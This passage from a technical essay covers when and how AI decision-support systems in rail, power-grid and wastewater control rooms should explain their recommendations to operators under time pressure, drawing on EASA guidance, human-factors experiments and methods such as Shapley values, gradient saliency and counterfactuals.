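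The earliest opportunity to explain is in training, before the operator's shift, when explanation uses none of the time available for the decision. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what people learn in training about how the system works and later use to work out why it did something. EASA adds that users could also learn in advance how their organisation has customised the system. But training covers general behaviour, so operators cannot learn from it that a particular recommendation depends on a faulty meter, and it may go out of date when the supplier retrains the model.

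EASA wants information to come before an action whenever the outcome affects how the operation proceeds. Its example is a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear. The crew should know first, and be able to acknowledge the action or not, because lowered gear changes how the aircraft performs. Advance notice also avoids startling people and gives them time to react. When a system only recommends actions, an explanation can change the decision only if it comes before the action, but it always uses some of the time the operator has to decide.

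Explaining *during* an action suits a system that acts under supervision. EASA's guidance for this case depends on the third clock, the duration of effects. Strategic information, which matters for a long time, can come while the system acts, but the more the information concerns short-term tactical steps, the more it should come beforehand. If a rescheduling system is rerouting six trains, the dispatcher should see the next diversion before it happens, and can read about the consequences for the evening timetable during the rerouting.

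EASA would have the AI explain itself after the action in four cases: the situation is time-critical, the applicant has another justified reason, the user asks for an explanation (perhaps after putting the AI on hold), or the designer wants to reinforce trust and update the user's understanding of the situation. Explaining afterwards takes none of the time the operator has to decide and prepares her for the next event, but it comes too late to help with the decision she has just made.

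EASA sees "no need or benefit" in real-time explanations for time-critical decisions. This is clearly right for a pilot with three seconds to react, since even looking at the text would use up time. It is too broad for decisions made over minutes, and EASA's guidance under another objective, on page 103, calls for concise explanations in "more time-critical situations" so that users can follow what the system is doing. The two statements are consistent only if "time-critical" covers a range of time limits, and neither passage gives a number.

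The time available for a decision can determine when to explain. An operator should get a concise explanation before she decides if she has time to read it, do her checks and choose. If there isn't time for even the shortest useful version, the explanation should wait until after the decision. A dispatcher with 90 seconds would get hers at once, but if another call left her with only 15, she would get it afterwards.

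EXP-16 covers explanations on request. An experienced operator can ignore them when the advice is obviously sound, but she will ask for one only if she already suspects something is wrong. On-request detail therefore works as a supplement to information she sees without asking.

### A line, a page and a record

The time operators have to decide differs from one event to the next, so no single length of explanation will suit them all. According to EASA, a detailed explanation may improve understanding but takes mental effort and slows people down in a critical situation, while a terse one may leave them without enough understanding to work with the system. A layered design avoids fixing one length in advance.

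The first layer is a line the operator can read at a glance. For the dispatcher it might be "Send freight 4107 via track 3, or the express waits 6 minutes. Answer by 14:32." A 45-second window is too short for the full explanation, but if she reads this line in five seconds and takes 20 to choose, she has 20 seconds left for one check. The line should give the deadline as a clock time, because "urgent" does not help her decide whether to finish a phone call first.

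The second layer is detail the operator can request, such as the trains affected, the alternatives and the data behind the forecast. The system should prepare it together with the recommendation, because a 40-second calculation after she asks would use nearly half of a 90-second window. The detail should open beside the first line so that the deadline stays visible. EASA would let designers set the amount of detail by default, let users set it themselves, or let the system adapt it to the situation within limits fixed in the design. For short windows, settings chosen before the shift are probably safest, because adjusting them during an incident takes time and a display that rearranges itself may confuse the operator when she is busiest.

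The third layer is a full record for investigators, trainers and the operator herself. Besides the recommendation and the explanation, it should include which details she opened and how much time she had left when she answered. The company can use those times to replace its estimated windows with measured ones.

An operator under pressure may never open the second layer of an explanation, so the first line should contain anything that could reverse her decision, including a warning that an important measurement is missing. We need experiments to find out how people treat explanations under time pressure.

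### If the window closes unanswered

Sometimes the operator does not answer, perhaps because she is still on the phone. EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover when explanations appear, but not what the system does if she does not answer. The specification has to define this for each type of decision, and there are three possibilities.

The system can **hold**, which means it changes nothing and withdraws the recommendation. This works when the present state is safe. If the signal before the junction stays at red, the freight train stops there and is delayed. Holding is a much worse option for an overloaded power line, because the overload may spread while nobody acts.

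The AI system can **fall back** on a simpler procedure agreed on beforehand, such as running the trains in timetable order or returning the task to manual control. For abnormal situations, EASA accepts that withdrawing the AI service may be the right strategy, provided the user is told what she will lose. The handover has to leave her enough time to act, and thirty seconds before the deadline is too late. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a framework for grid assistants in which the system raises an alarm in advance when its confidence in an action is low, to keep the human in the loop. Developers can also train a system to do this. In one contest of the *Learning to Run a Power Network* series, according to Mussi and colleagues, part of the score depended on whether the AI agent sent an alarm when it could not solve a problem.

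Or the system can **act** on its own recommendation. That is defensible if waiting is clearly more dangerous than a mistaken action, if somebody can reverse the action, and if the company has approved the system to act. A system that carries out its recommendations whenever nobody objects has in effect moved from EASA's Level 1, where the human decides and acts, to Level 2, where the human oversees. Its designers then have to show that the operator has time to veto the action, and she needs more time if they ask her to read more information first. They should not treat silence as consent, because the operator may not have seen the recommendation.

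The first line should state whichever default applies, such as "No answer by 14:32: train stops at the junction signal." An operator who knows the default is harmless can let it happen and spend her 90 seconds on something else. The button for accepting the recommendation should disappear at the deadline, so that she cannot carry out an expired plan.

### Changing advice, late explanations and simultaneous alerts

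An operator may fail to decide within a correctly calculated window if the system's recommendation keeps changing. If the system updates every 30 seconds and a dispatcher needs 75 seconds to decide, it will recalculate at least twice before she has finished. If the recommendation changes each time, she has to start again and may never reach a decision. Such changes are likely on a railway, where, as Mussi and colleagues point out, adjusting operations after a disruption can set off a cascade of further changes.

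Freezing the display solves this, but she may then accept an outdated plan. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text still while she reads and interrupt only if the plan has become unsafe or impossible. The system should check the plan again when she accepts it. If it has to replace the recommendation, it should mark what has changed so that she doesn't have to reread everything.

Explanations can also arrive late, usually because the method that produces them is slower than the model giving the advice. If the dispatcher's explanation appears 40 seconds after the recommendation, she has 50 seconds left for work that needs 75. She will either decide without it or wait and miss the deadline. The explanation may also belong to an earlier version of the advice, so both should show the time of the data they use. When the software cannot deliver an explanation in time, the display should immediately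 show "No explanation before the deadline", and the explanation should go into the record.

Several alerts at once are the hardest case, because each alert adds to the "other duties" in the calculation for the next. If two recommendations reach the dispatcher together, each with a window of 90 seconds, dealing with the first leaves her 15 seconds for the second. Mussi and colleagues describe grid operators who already have to sort and connect alarms from many screens and separate applications before they can act, and who end up with too much information and too little understanding of the underlying problem. The assistant they propose would attach a confidence level to each alert and avoid sending too many. They also cite a method that ranks congested lines so that operators can relieve the critical ones first.

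The system should rank alerts by both the potential harm and the time remaining. A serious overload with twenty minutes left can wait while the operator deals with a smaller one with two minutes left. Alerts with a common cause should appear as one. If the operator still doesn't have time to handle every problem, the system should pass one to a colleague or let the less harmful default take effect, and show the operator which it has done.

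## What the operator needs to be told

In a 90-second window the dispatcher can read only a few lines, and what a designer should put in them depends on the dispatcher's task. Besides accepting recommendations and supervising automatic action, she may have to take over a problem the system has partly handled, or tell a colleague at the end of a shift about things that are no longer on any screen.

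### Matching the content to the task

| Content | Accepting a recommendation | Supervising automatic action | Taking over | Handing over a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | What is wrong, where, and which data show it | What the system is responding to now | What remains unsolved and how fast it is growing | Open problems, and any the next shift should expect |
| Proposed action | The exact step and the deadline | The next step and when it will start | What the system has done and what it left unfinished | Actions still in force, and whether a person or the system chose them |
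| Predicted effect | The state of the network afterwards, including new risks | The readings to expect if the action is working | What will happen if nobody acts | When somebody must reverse each action |
| Alternatives | Another option, and the result of doing nothing | How to stop or change the action, and until when | Options that are still open | Options the shift rejected, and why |
| Constraints | Limits the plan takes into account | Priorities and limits in the system's settings | Equipment and staff that are unavailable | Temporary limits and changed settings |
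| Confidence | How sure the forecast is, and what would change it | Any sharp fall in confidence | Which readings are doubtful | Advice that turned out wrong |
| Signs that the system is outside its limits | A warning ahead of the recommendation | An alarm early enough to take over | Which limit it passed, and which functions have stopped | Whether it is still outside them |

The "taking over" column contains hardly any reasons. Suppose an automatic rescheduling system has diverted three of six trains when a track sensor fails and the system returns control to the dispatcher. She can find out later why it picked those three, but she has to know right away which drivers already have new instructions. If she assumes all six trains are on their old routes, she may send two of them towards the same platform.

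Shift handovers are less urgent but easy to leave out of a specification. If the afternoon supervisor raises the minimum delay at which the system intervenes, the evening dispatcher will see that it no longer fixes some shorter delays and may think it is faulty.

The constraints row is the hardest to fill in without asking operators, since experienced staff often refuse a plan for reasons nobody has written down. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, collected such reasons by showing grid operators possible network configurations and asking whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into constraints for the software. This improves plans and shortens explanations, because the operator needs no warning about a problem the software already rules out. The constraints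 worth displaying are those the software cannot check, such as whether a crew is working at the substation.

### The transparency model, level by level

The best-known scheme for sorting this kind of information is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues developed in military research and published in 2014. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and the model has one level of information for each of these. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the levels, which apply to the grid assistant as follows.

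- **Level 1** covers the system's current state, goals and plans. For the grid assistant, this would be "Line 214 is above its limit. Plan: open the coupler at Eastfield."
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. "Wind output is rising faster than forecast. Only actions that take effect within eight minutes qualify."
- **Level 3** covers its predictions, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in both. "Line 214 should fall to 91 per cent of its limit within three minutes, or to 96 per cent if the wind keeps rising."

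Despite their name, the levels are independent kinds of information, so a display could show plans and predictions with very little reasoning. Designers need to know whether it should when operators have little time to decide. The main experiments on the model don't test this, because they add the levels cumulatively. Participants see plans, then plans with reasoning, then plans with reasoning and predictions. No group sees only plans and predictions.

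The model also has no separate place for alternatives, and information originally travels only from the system to the person. The 2018 paper expands the model so that information about goals, reasoning and responsibilities travels both ways. An operator who sees that a plan depends on three constraints could tell the system to drop one that no longer matters. A grid engineer could tell the assistant about the maintenance crew and get a new plan, if there is time for her to type and for the assistant to recalculate.

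### Supervising ships that steer themselves

Most experiments on the model use students or other people without professional experience of the task. Van de Merwe's research on automated ships is more useful here because it involves working navigators. It assumes that ships will one day avoid collisions by themselves while a person supervises, perhaps from a control centre on shore, and takes over when something unforeseen happens.

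The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* began with observations of and interviews with 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when they avoid a collision. Five navigators then helped design layered displays in workshops. At a minimum, the displays show what the system has decided and what it plans to do, and further layers show its reasoning.

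van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, tested the idea on 34 navigators. They had to interpret the information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, while the researchers varied how much of its reasoning was visible and how complex the traffic was. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but had no effect on mental workload. The thesis concludes that insight into a system's reasoning is an important condition for supervising it safely.

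Performance included the time navigators took to understand a situation, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution when time is critical. Their measure of workload would not reveal a delay, because a supervisor may feel no busier with an extra layer on the screen and still finish reading too late. The navigators' task was also to interpret a display, so the study does not show how well they would have stopped a bad manoeuvre.

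### Does more detail build trust?

Suppliers and researchers often defend detailed explanations by arguing that operators will trust a system more if they can see how it works. Several experiments support this claim about trust. In one from the 2018 review, participants watched for threats in a simulated landscape while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot's reasoning better and trusted the robot most when its display included predictions as well as plans and reasons. Differences between displays accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension and did not affect workload. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit.

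*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports a stronger result. College students directed unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent that offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. In three of the eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. The students were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they saw all three levels. They also trusted the agent more, and their workload and response time did not increase.

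The errors in that experiment resemble the case of the maintenance crew. If the display lists the plan's assumptions, the operator can compare them with what she knows and notice where they differ. This is probably the best argument for including some reasoning even when time is short.

When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a revised display, participants again performed best with the most information, but they took longer to respond. The two displays differed in layout, so the delay from added detail may depend heavily on how a designer presents it.

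The experiments with an agent called RoboLeader show most clearly why trust should not be the goal. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other jobs, and RoboLeader sometimes proposed a change of route. One group received only the proposal. Another also received the reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead". A third received the reason and when the information had arrived, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". The reason alone made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. Adding the time removed this benefit, and people performed about as badly as those given no reason. Both of these groups reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group given the reason alone, which performed best.

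The review's explanation is that participants might not have known whether an hour-old report of fog made the detour more or less sensible. Operators need to know how old the data are, but "Measured at 13:58" is easier to interpret than "1 hour", and a warning that the reading is too old to use is even better.

In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants could see information about both routes. Giving them reasons helped little, and it seemed to harm the performance of those who had described themselves as prone to complacency. An explanation may add little when the operator can already see the facts needed to compare the options.

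Added detail left workload unchanged in the experiments with the robot, the planning agent and the ship displays, which gives less support than expected to the usual objection that detail overloads people. In one exception, Helldin and colleagues found that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved trust and performance in a target-classification task, but slowed decisions and increased workload. Even so, lost time and ambiguous information seem to be more serious risks than overload.

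Operators may also gain little from a confidence figure. *When Transparency Fails* reports a simulated ship task with a reliable but imperfect decision aid, which sometimes displayed a confidence value based on how difficult the situation was. People who followed the aid passed other ships at safer distances, but seeing the confidence value didn't make people follow it more often or manoeuvre more safely. This may be because a figure like "72 per cent" doesn't tell people what to check, as a statement like "The forecast depends on one wind farm's data, which are 20 minutes old" would.

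These findings may also depend on the kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, concluded that transparency can compensate for the harm caused by hidden automation of individual components. They warned developers not to assume it does the same for agent-like systems, which grid assistants and rescheduling tools increasingly resemble.

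### Advice under time pressure

The experiments so far mostly vary the content of the explanation. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied the time available and when the advice appeared. Members of the public acted as doctors to imaginary aliens, working through a set of logical rules to choose one of several medicines for each patient. The AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason, an intermediate symptom that led to that medicine. It recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 per cent and a wrong one the remaining 20 per cent.

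Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A mixed group got either arrangement, or no advice, at random. Half of all participants worked with a timer that recommended 60 seconds for each patient. The results below come from the larger experiment, with 316 people. The score gives half a point for an inferior medicine. The last column shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or inferior.

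| Help | Score, without → with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timer | Poor advice followed, without → with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Without a timer, it made little difference when the advice appeared. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were about 14 seconds faster than those who answered before seeing it, but they also followed poor advice more often. The two groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable, so showing the advice first was the better choice on these puzzles.

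People followed poor advice less often, but oddly their scores were not clearly better. Since 40 per cent of the advice was poor, following it 15 percentage points less often means that they avoided copying it in roughly 6 more cases out of 100. Their average score rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. Presumably some people who rejected poor advice then chose another poor answer. A dispatcher who rejects a bad diversion still needs a good one, which is a reason to display at least one alternative.

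The trade-off is different where errors have serious consequences. A puzzle-solver who copies a wrong answer loses one point, while a grid operator who copies one may overload another line. Asking the operator to commit to her own answer before she sees the recommendation would protect her better, if there is time. For the dispatcher in the railway example, another 14 seconds would use up almost all her spare time, though puzzle times do not transfer directly to railways. A quicker variant, which none of these experiments tested, would be to ask her to confirm which train conflict she thinks is the serious one before the recommendation appears.

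Time pressure can also make people rely on advice less. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which participants always answered before they saw the advice, and usually relied on it less when they had less time to reconsider. A hurried operator may accept advice too readily if she sees it first, but may have no time to change her mind if she has already decided.

#### Who relies too much

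Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups according to how often they followed poor advice. The division was fairly stable, and behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted behaviour in the next ten. People who over-relied also tended to answer faster. The researchers used questionnaires to measure the five standard personality traits, enjoyment of hard thinking and people's own view of how they cope with time pressure, but found no significant relationship between any of these and over-reliance.

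With AI advice, the more cautious half of participants did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the over-reliers did not beat both. Under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice raised the over-reliers' accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent, but mainly slowed the cautious participants down. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests reserving the slower procedure for difficult cases and for people who need it. Giving control-room colleagues different displays would need careful thought, since they have to understand one another's screens.

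In a smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without the timer. Those who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. The timer did not significantly increase over-reliance in this experiment, perhaps because the habit carried over into the untimed periods and made the two conditions harder to compare. If operators behave the same way, they could keep rushing after an urgent period ends.

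All of this evidence comes from amateurs solving puzzles in about a minute, with every relevant fact on the screen and nobody at risk. Control-room staff, by contrast, know their network and often have to look beyond the screen for information. The experiments also had no group that received recommendations without reasons, so they measured the effect of timing but not the effect of the explanations themselves.

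### One recommendation or evidence about several options

"Evaluative AI" gives the operator evidence for and against a range of options, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject, and leaves her to choose. She has to compare the options rather than simply approve one, and she can consider facts the software lacks. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name GridOptions as an application of this approach. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, developed GridOptions for its own control room.

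*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the tool, which covers a congested part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. At a substation, lines meet on metal bars, and opening the coupler between two bars reroutes the current. In the evening, operators check whether the grid will be secure the next day. GridOptions has about an hour to search, in five steps, for sequences of switching operations that would prevent overloads.

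1. It calculates the power flows for all the relevant configurations at each time step of the day. It does this with all equipment working and again with each element out of service, a check that engineers call N-1.
2. It keeps configurations that stay within the limits for a long time.
3. It links these into strategies for the whole day, using many different weightings of the objectives. One weighting might favour low line loading and another few switching operations.
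4. It groups the strategies by the substations they use and picks representatives, which leaves about 20 to 30.
5. It recalculates the flows for those strategies with the simulator that the control room already uses.

The operator sees a table of strategies. For each time step, it gives the highest line loading with and without an equipment failure, the number of substations to switch, and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds. One row shows the default of keeping all couplers closed, which operators prefer when it is feasible. The table also marks equipment that nobody can switch remotely.

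The table gives the consequences of each plan in terms the operators already use, without explaining the algorithm. Two of the tool's five objectives concern line loading, and the other three concern how complicated the plan is to carry out. Later TenneT work keeps that balance. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) judges plans by the worst line loading after a failure, the complexity of the configuration, the number of switching actions and the time spent away from the normal configuration.

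The evaluation of GridOptions compared only the strategies themselves. Viebahn and colleagues found that the tool's strategies were a significant improvement both on taking no switching action and on the strategies operators already knew. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool showed that even simple strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent. Neither result shows whether an operator using the table makes a better choice than one who sees only the top strategy, how long she takes, or whether she notices a flawed plan.

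Offering several options also doesn't protect against a wrong forecast, because all 30 strategies will share the mistake. Their agreement may even reassure the operator.

Some evidence from outside control rooms favours informing people over steering them. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) reports an online experiment with 180 people. Descriptive explanations, which inform a person's own decision, did better than prescriptive ones, which guide the person towards a predetermined choice.

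When an operator has only minutes to decide, the bottleneck is reading the options, since computing them can be fast. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), a research demonstration produces a set of switching actions in less than a second, along with their expected effects and a check for further failures. But nobody can compare 30 strategies in twelve minutes while doing other work. A reasonable display for short windows would show the recommended action, one alternative that works in a different way, and the result of doing nothing, all with the same few measures. If the operator has time for only one option, a recommendation with its main risk is more useful than a comparison she cannot finish.

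### Different users at a treatment plant

Wastewater plants, like aviation, have several audiences for explanations. SINTEF's *FAITH* work, part of a European project on trustworthy AI, includes a pilot project at Veas, Norway's largest wastewater treatment plant. AI there supports denitrification, the removal of nitrogen from the water.

*Explanations for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure (2025)*, a position paper from researchers at SINTEF and Veas, draws three lessons from the project. Explanations work better when designers aim them at particular users, and they need to lead to action. Designers also have to consider what happens when an explanation is inaccurate. The paper also discusses how explanations could help people who assess or audit the AI.

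Suppose the AI advises adding more of a chemical that feeds the nitrogen-removing bacteria. The operator on duty needs to know how much to add, by when, and which reading should change afterwards. A process engineer reviewing the month would rather see how often the advice was right at different water temperatures. An auditor needs evidence that staff could have rejected the advice.

The lesson about inaccuracy, which EASA's objective on valid explanations also addresses, is particularly important if operators act on explanations. An operator who trusts a wrong explanation may adjust the wrong tank, when ignoring it might have done no harm. The three lessons are reflections on an unfinished project, not experimental findings, but they fit the RoboLeader results, where a few ambiguous words undid the benefit of a good reason.

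### One alert, written twice

It is 14:00, and the grid assistant has detected the overload that leaves the operator twelve minutes to decide. All the names and figures are invented. A poor alert might read:

> HIGH CONGESTION RISK. AI recommends action T-17 (confidence 0.91). Main factors: wind_fc_2 (+0.34), load_214 (+0.29), hour (+0.11). Accept / Reject

The operator has to look up what T-17 does. She cannot tell when the overload will become serious, how long she has, or what will happen to the neighbouring lines. The factors may correctly describe the model's calculation, but they give her nothing to verify, and "0.91" could refer to the forecast, the action or both. Pressing "Accept" is the quickest way to dismiss the alert.

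A better one would be:

> **Line 214 is overloaded: 103% now, 112% by 14:20. Decide by 14:12.**
> **Check first:** the meter on line 214 reads 6% higher than its backup.
> **Proposed:** open the Eastfield coupler. Line 214 falls to 91% and line 208 rises to 88%.
> **Assumes:** nobody is working at Eastfield. The assistant has no crew data.
> **Alternative:** use the Northam battery. Line 214 falls to 97%, and you can stop at any time.
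> **No answer by 14:12:** nothing is switched, and line 214 may disconnect at about 14:20.

The meter warning comes before the proposal because, if the meter is wrong, there may be no overload. If the backup reading is right, line 214 is at about 97 per cent of its limit now, though it might still pass the limit before 14:20. The operator can call the substation about both the meter and the crew. If nobody answers, she can use the battery, which works less well but does not require Eastfield to be empty. She can also open the forecast inputs and the effects of a further equipment failure beside these six lines. But if a further failure would overload another line, the proposal itself should include that, because it might lead her to choose the battery.

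## Ways of producing the explanation

The better alert about line 214 needed no special explanation technique. The warning came from comparing two meters, and the predicted loads for the coupler and the battery came from a power-flow calculation. Special techniques become useful when an operator needs to know why a trained model gave a particular output. They differ in what they calculate, how long they take and how they mislead.

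### Feature attribution with Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for a model's output. Its best-known form, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the average difference she makes to the profit across all the groups of colleagues she could join. In a model, the inputs replace the employees and the prediction replaces the profit.

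The calculation needs the model, the current inputs and a rule for what the model receives when an input is "absent". For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are present. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the inputs could be added.

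Suppose a model forecasts a train's delay from two facts, a signal fault (A) and a late crew (B).

| Inputs present | Forecast delay in minutes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| A only | 5 |
| B only | 3 |
| Both | 10 |

If A comes first, it adds 3 minutes (from 2 to 5). If it comes second, it adds 7 (from 3 to 10), so its share is the average, 5 minutes. B adds either 1 or 5 minutes, so its share is 3. The shares add up to 8 minutes, the difference between the full forecast of 10 and the starting value of 2. The dispatcher would typically see the shares as two bars, with A's the longer.

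Those bars are easy to misread as the time saved by fixing each problem. The signal fault's bar shows five minutes, but repairing the signal would cut the model's forecast from 10 minutes to 3, saving seven. In the model, a fresh crew would save five minutes, not the three shown. The bars differ from the savings because the two problems make each other worse, and the Shapley value splits that joint effect between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) warns against reading attributions as the effect of changing an input. Even the seven minutes are only the model's forecast, and the real railway may behave differently.

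The exact calculation can also take too long. With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, so at a thousandth of a second each, it takes over 17 minutes, and the grid operator has twelve. Chen and colleagues survey 24 algorithms that shorten the calculation. Some sample the combinations, which works for any model but makes the shares vary from run to run. Others use the structure of a particular kind of model, such as a set of decision trees, and are much faster.

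#### Inputs that move together

Inputs in a control room are rarely independent. For example, wind speed, wind output and the load on nearby lines rise and fall together. This distorts Shapley values because the software has to substitute a value for each input it removes.

One approach, the *marginal* method, takes replacement values from past records without checking whether they fit the remaining inputs, so it can produce impossible cases. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a person under 16 who holds a driving licence. On a railway, it might be a train that is both stopped at a platform and travelling at 90 km/h. The model's training data contained no such cases, so its output for them could be almost anything, and that output is used to calculate the shares.

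The *conditional* method uses only replacements that fit the remaining inputs, but it can credit an input the model doesn't use. Suppose the grid assistant receives readings from a main meter and a backup but uses only the main one. The two readings nearly always agree, and the main reading raises the forecast by 12 percentage points. The marginal method assigns all 12 points to the main meter, while the conditional method assigns about six to each meter because either reading can be used to predict the other. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes the same problem with a two-input function that uses only the first input.

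Chen and colleagues consider both methods legitimate, because the marginal one describes which inputs the model uses and the conditional one describes what information its output depends on. The marginal method is better for tracing a bad meter, despite the impossible cases. A display can also group related inputs, as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) recommends, because a top-ten list may omit many correlated inputs that together matter a great deal. A single bar for "wind" would also be easier to read.

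*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one, so more computing power does not remove every error. Different attribution methods can also rank the same inputs differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If a supplier's display lists "main factors", the buyer should ask which method produced them and what it substituted for missing inputs.

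### Gradient saliency and an air-route agent

Gradient saliency is much faster. It measures how much a very small change in each input would change the output, and for a neural network, a single backward calculation gives all of these sensitivities.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, applied it to a simplified air-route agent. One aircraft crosses a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles, with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 in the middle. At each step the agent turns it five degrees left, five degrees right or not at all. A neural network receives six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. For each action it produces a *Q-value*, the total future reward it predicts if the agent takes that action. The saliency is the gradient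 of the highest Q-value with respect to the inputs:

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

The output is a set of bar charts, with one bar for each input. On a sample flight, the bars for the no-fly zone were highest around steps 150 to 200, when the aircraft was passing close to it. After that, the bars for the distance to the target were the largest. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent shifting its attention from safety to its destination.

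That interpretation is plausible, but the charts don't establish it. The paper describes a single zone in a fixed position. If the zone never moved during training, the network could not have learned how its predictions should change when the zone moves, so the gradient for those coordinates may mean very little.

The charts also show what affects the value of the best action, not what made it better than the others, so they don't explain why the aircraft turned left. If moving the zone lowered all three Q-values equally, the zone's bar would be tall even though the choice stayed the same. The gradient of the difference between two Q-values would be more informative.

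Gradients can even hide an important input. Sarpong and Commey give the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*). As *x* rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, but at *x* = 1 the gradient is only 0.034. An overload warning that has nearly reached its maximum could likewise appear insensitive to the load that caused it. Integrated Gradients corrects this by adding up the gradients along a path from a reference value to the current one. It needs more calculations, and the result depends on the reference.

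No operators tested the air-route charts, so there is no evidence that they help controllers. Saliency is fast enough for almost any decision window, but it is better suited to developers, who can use it to find inputs that affect the AI's output when they shouldn't.

### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the system's output. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who would have been approved with another $10,000 of income. Another $50,000 would also have been enough, but knowing the smaller change is more useful to her.

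*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states the search as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, with *x* as the actual inputs and *f* as the model:

find x′ that minimises distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ ∈ P

*P* is the set of plausible and feasible inputs. Restricting the search to *P* is optional in the general definition but necessary for infrastructure. Without this constraint, the search could lower the load on line 214 while leaving generation, demand and every other line unchanged, which is physically impossible. *P* should also exclude inputs that break operating rules. For example, "If the freight train had used track 2" doesn't help a dispatcher if the train is too long for track 2.

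Software can apply the same idea to conventional optimisation. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, Fritz and Bukhsh (2025) answer questions such as "Why was this generator not dispatched?" by looking for the smallest change in electricity demand that would have altered the optimal solution. This requires one optimisation inside another. The outer one varies the demand, and the inner one works out the best use of the generators to meet it. Conventional methods can be too slow for this, but Fritz and Bukhsh found that data from previously solved cases could speed up the search considerably.

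Users can also specify whether an input must rise or fall. *Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2024) allowed such limits in an experiment that looked for changes that would raise the predicted speed on a suburban road to 56 km/h between 9:00 and 10:00. *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) seeks several different sets of changes, each close to the original situation, which suits planning better than a decision that must be made within 90 seconds.

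The right constraints on the search depend on what the operator wants to find out. If she wants another way to relieve the line, the search should change only things she controls, such as the battery. If she wants to know whether the recommendation depends on a faulty meter, only that meter's reading should change, even if the result is physically inconsistent, because faulty meters do produce inconsistent data. This doesn't require a search, because the assistant can substitute the backup reading, run once more and display "With the backup reading, no switching needed." This check may be the most useful counterfactual when there are only minutes to decide.

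The size of the smallest change that would reverse a recommendation is also informative. If a 0.2 per cent fall in load would reverse it and the meter is accurate to 1 per cent, measurement error alone could account for the recommendation. But the smallest change does not identify the cause of a problem, and several different changes may be equally small.

Contrastive explanations compare one answer with another, for example in response to "Why the coupler rather than the battery?" Mussi and colleagues describe a planning method that answers "why not Y?" by producing an alternative plan that includes Y and comparing it with the original. They note that existing contrastive methods for planning and reinforcement learning all depend on the type of model. A contrastive explanation is often the easiest kind for an operator to use because it compares two actions she could take.

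### Surrogate decision trees

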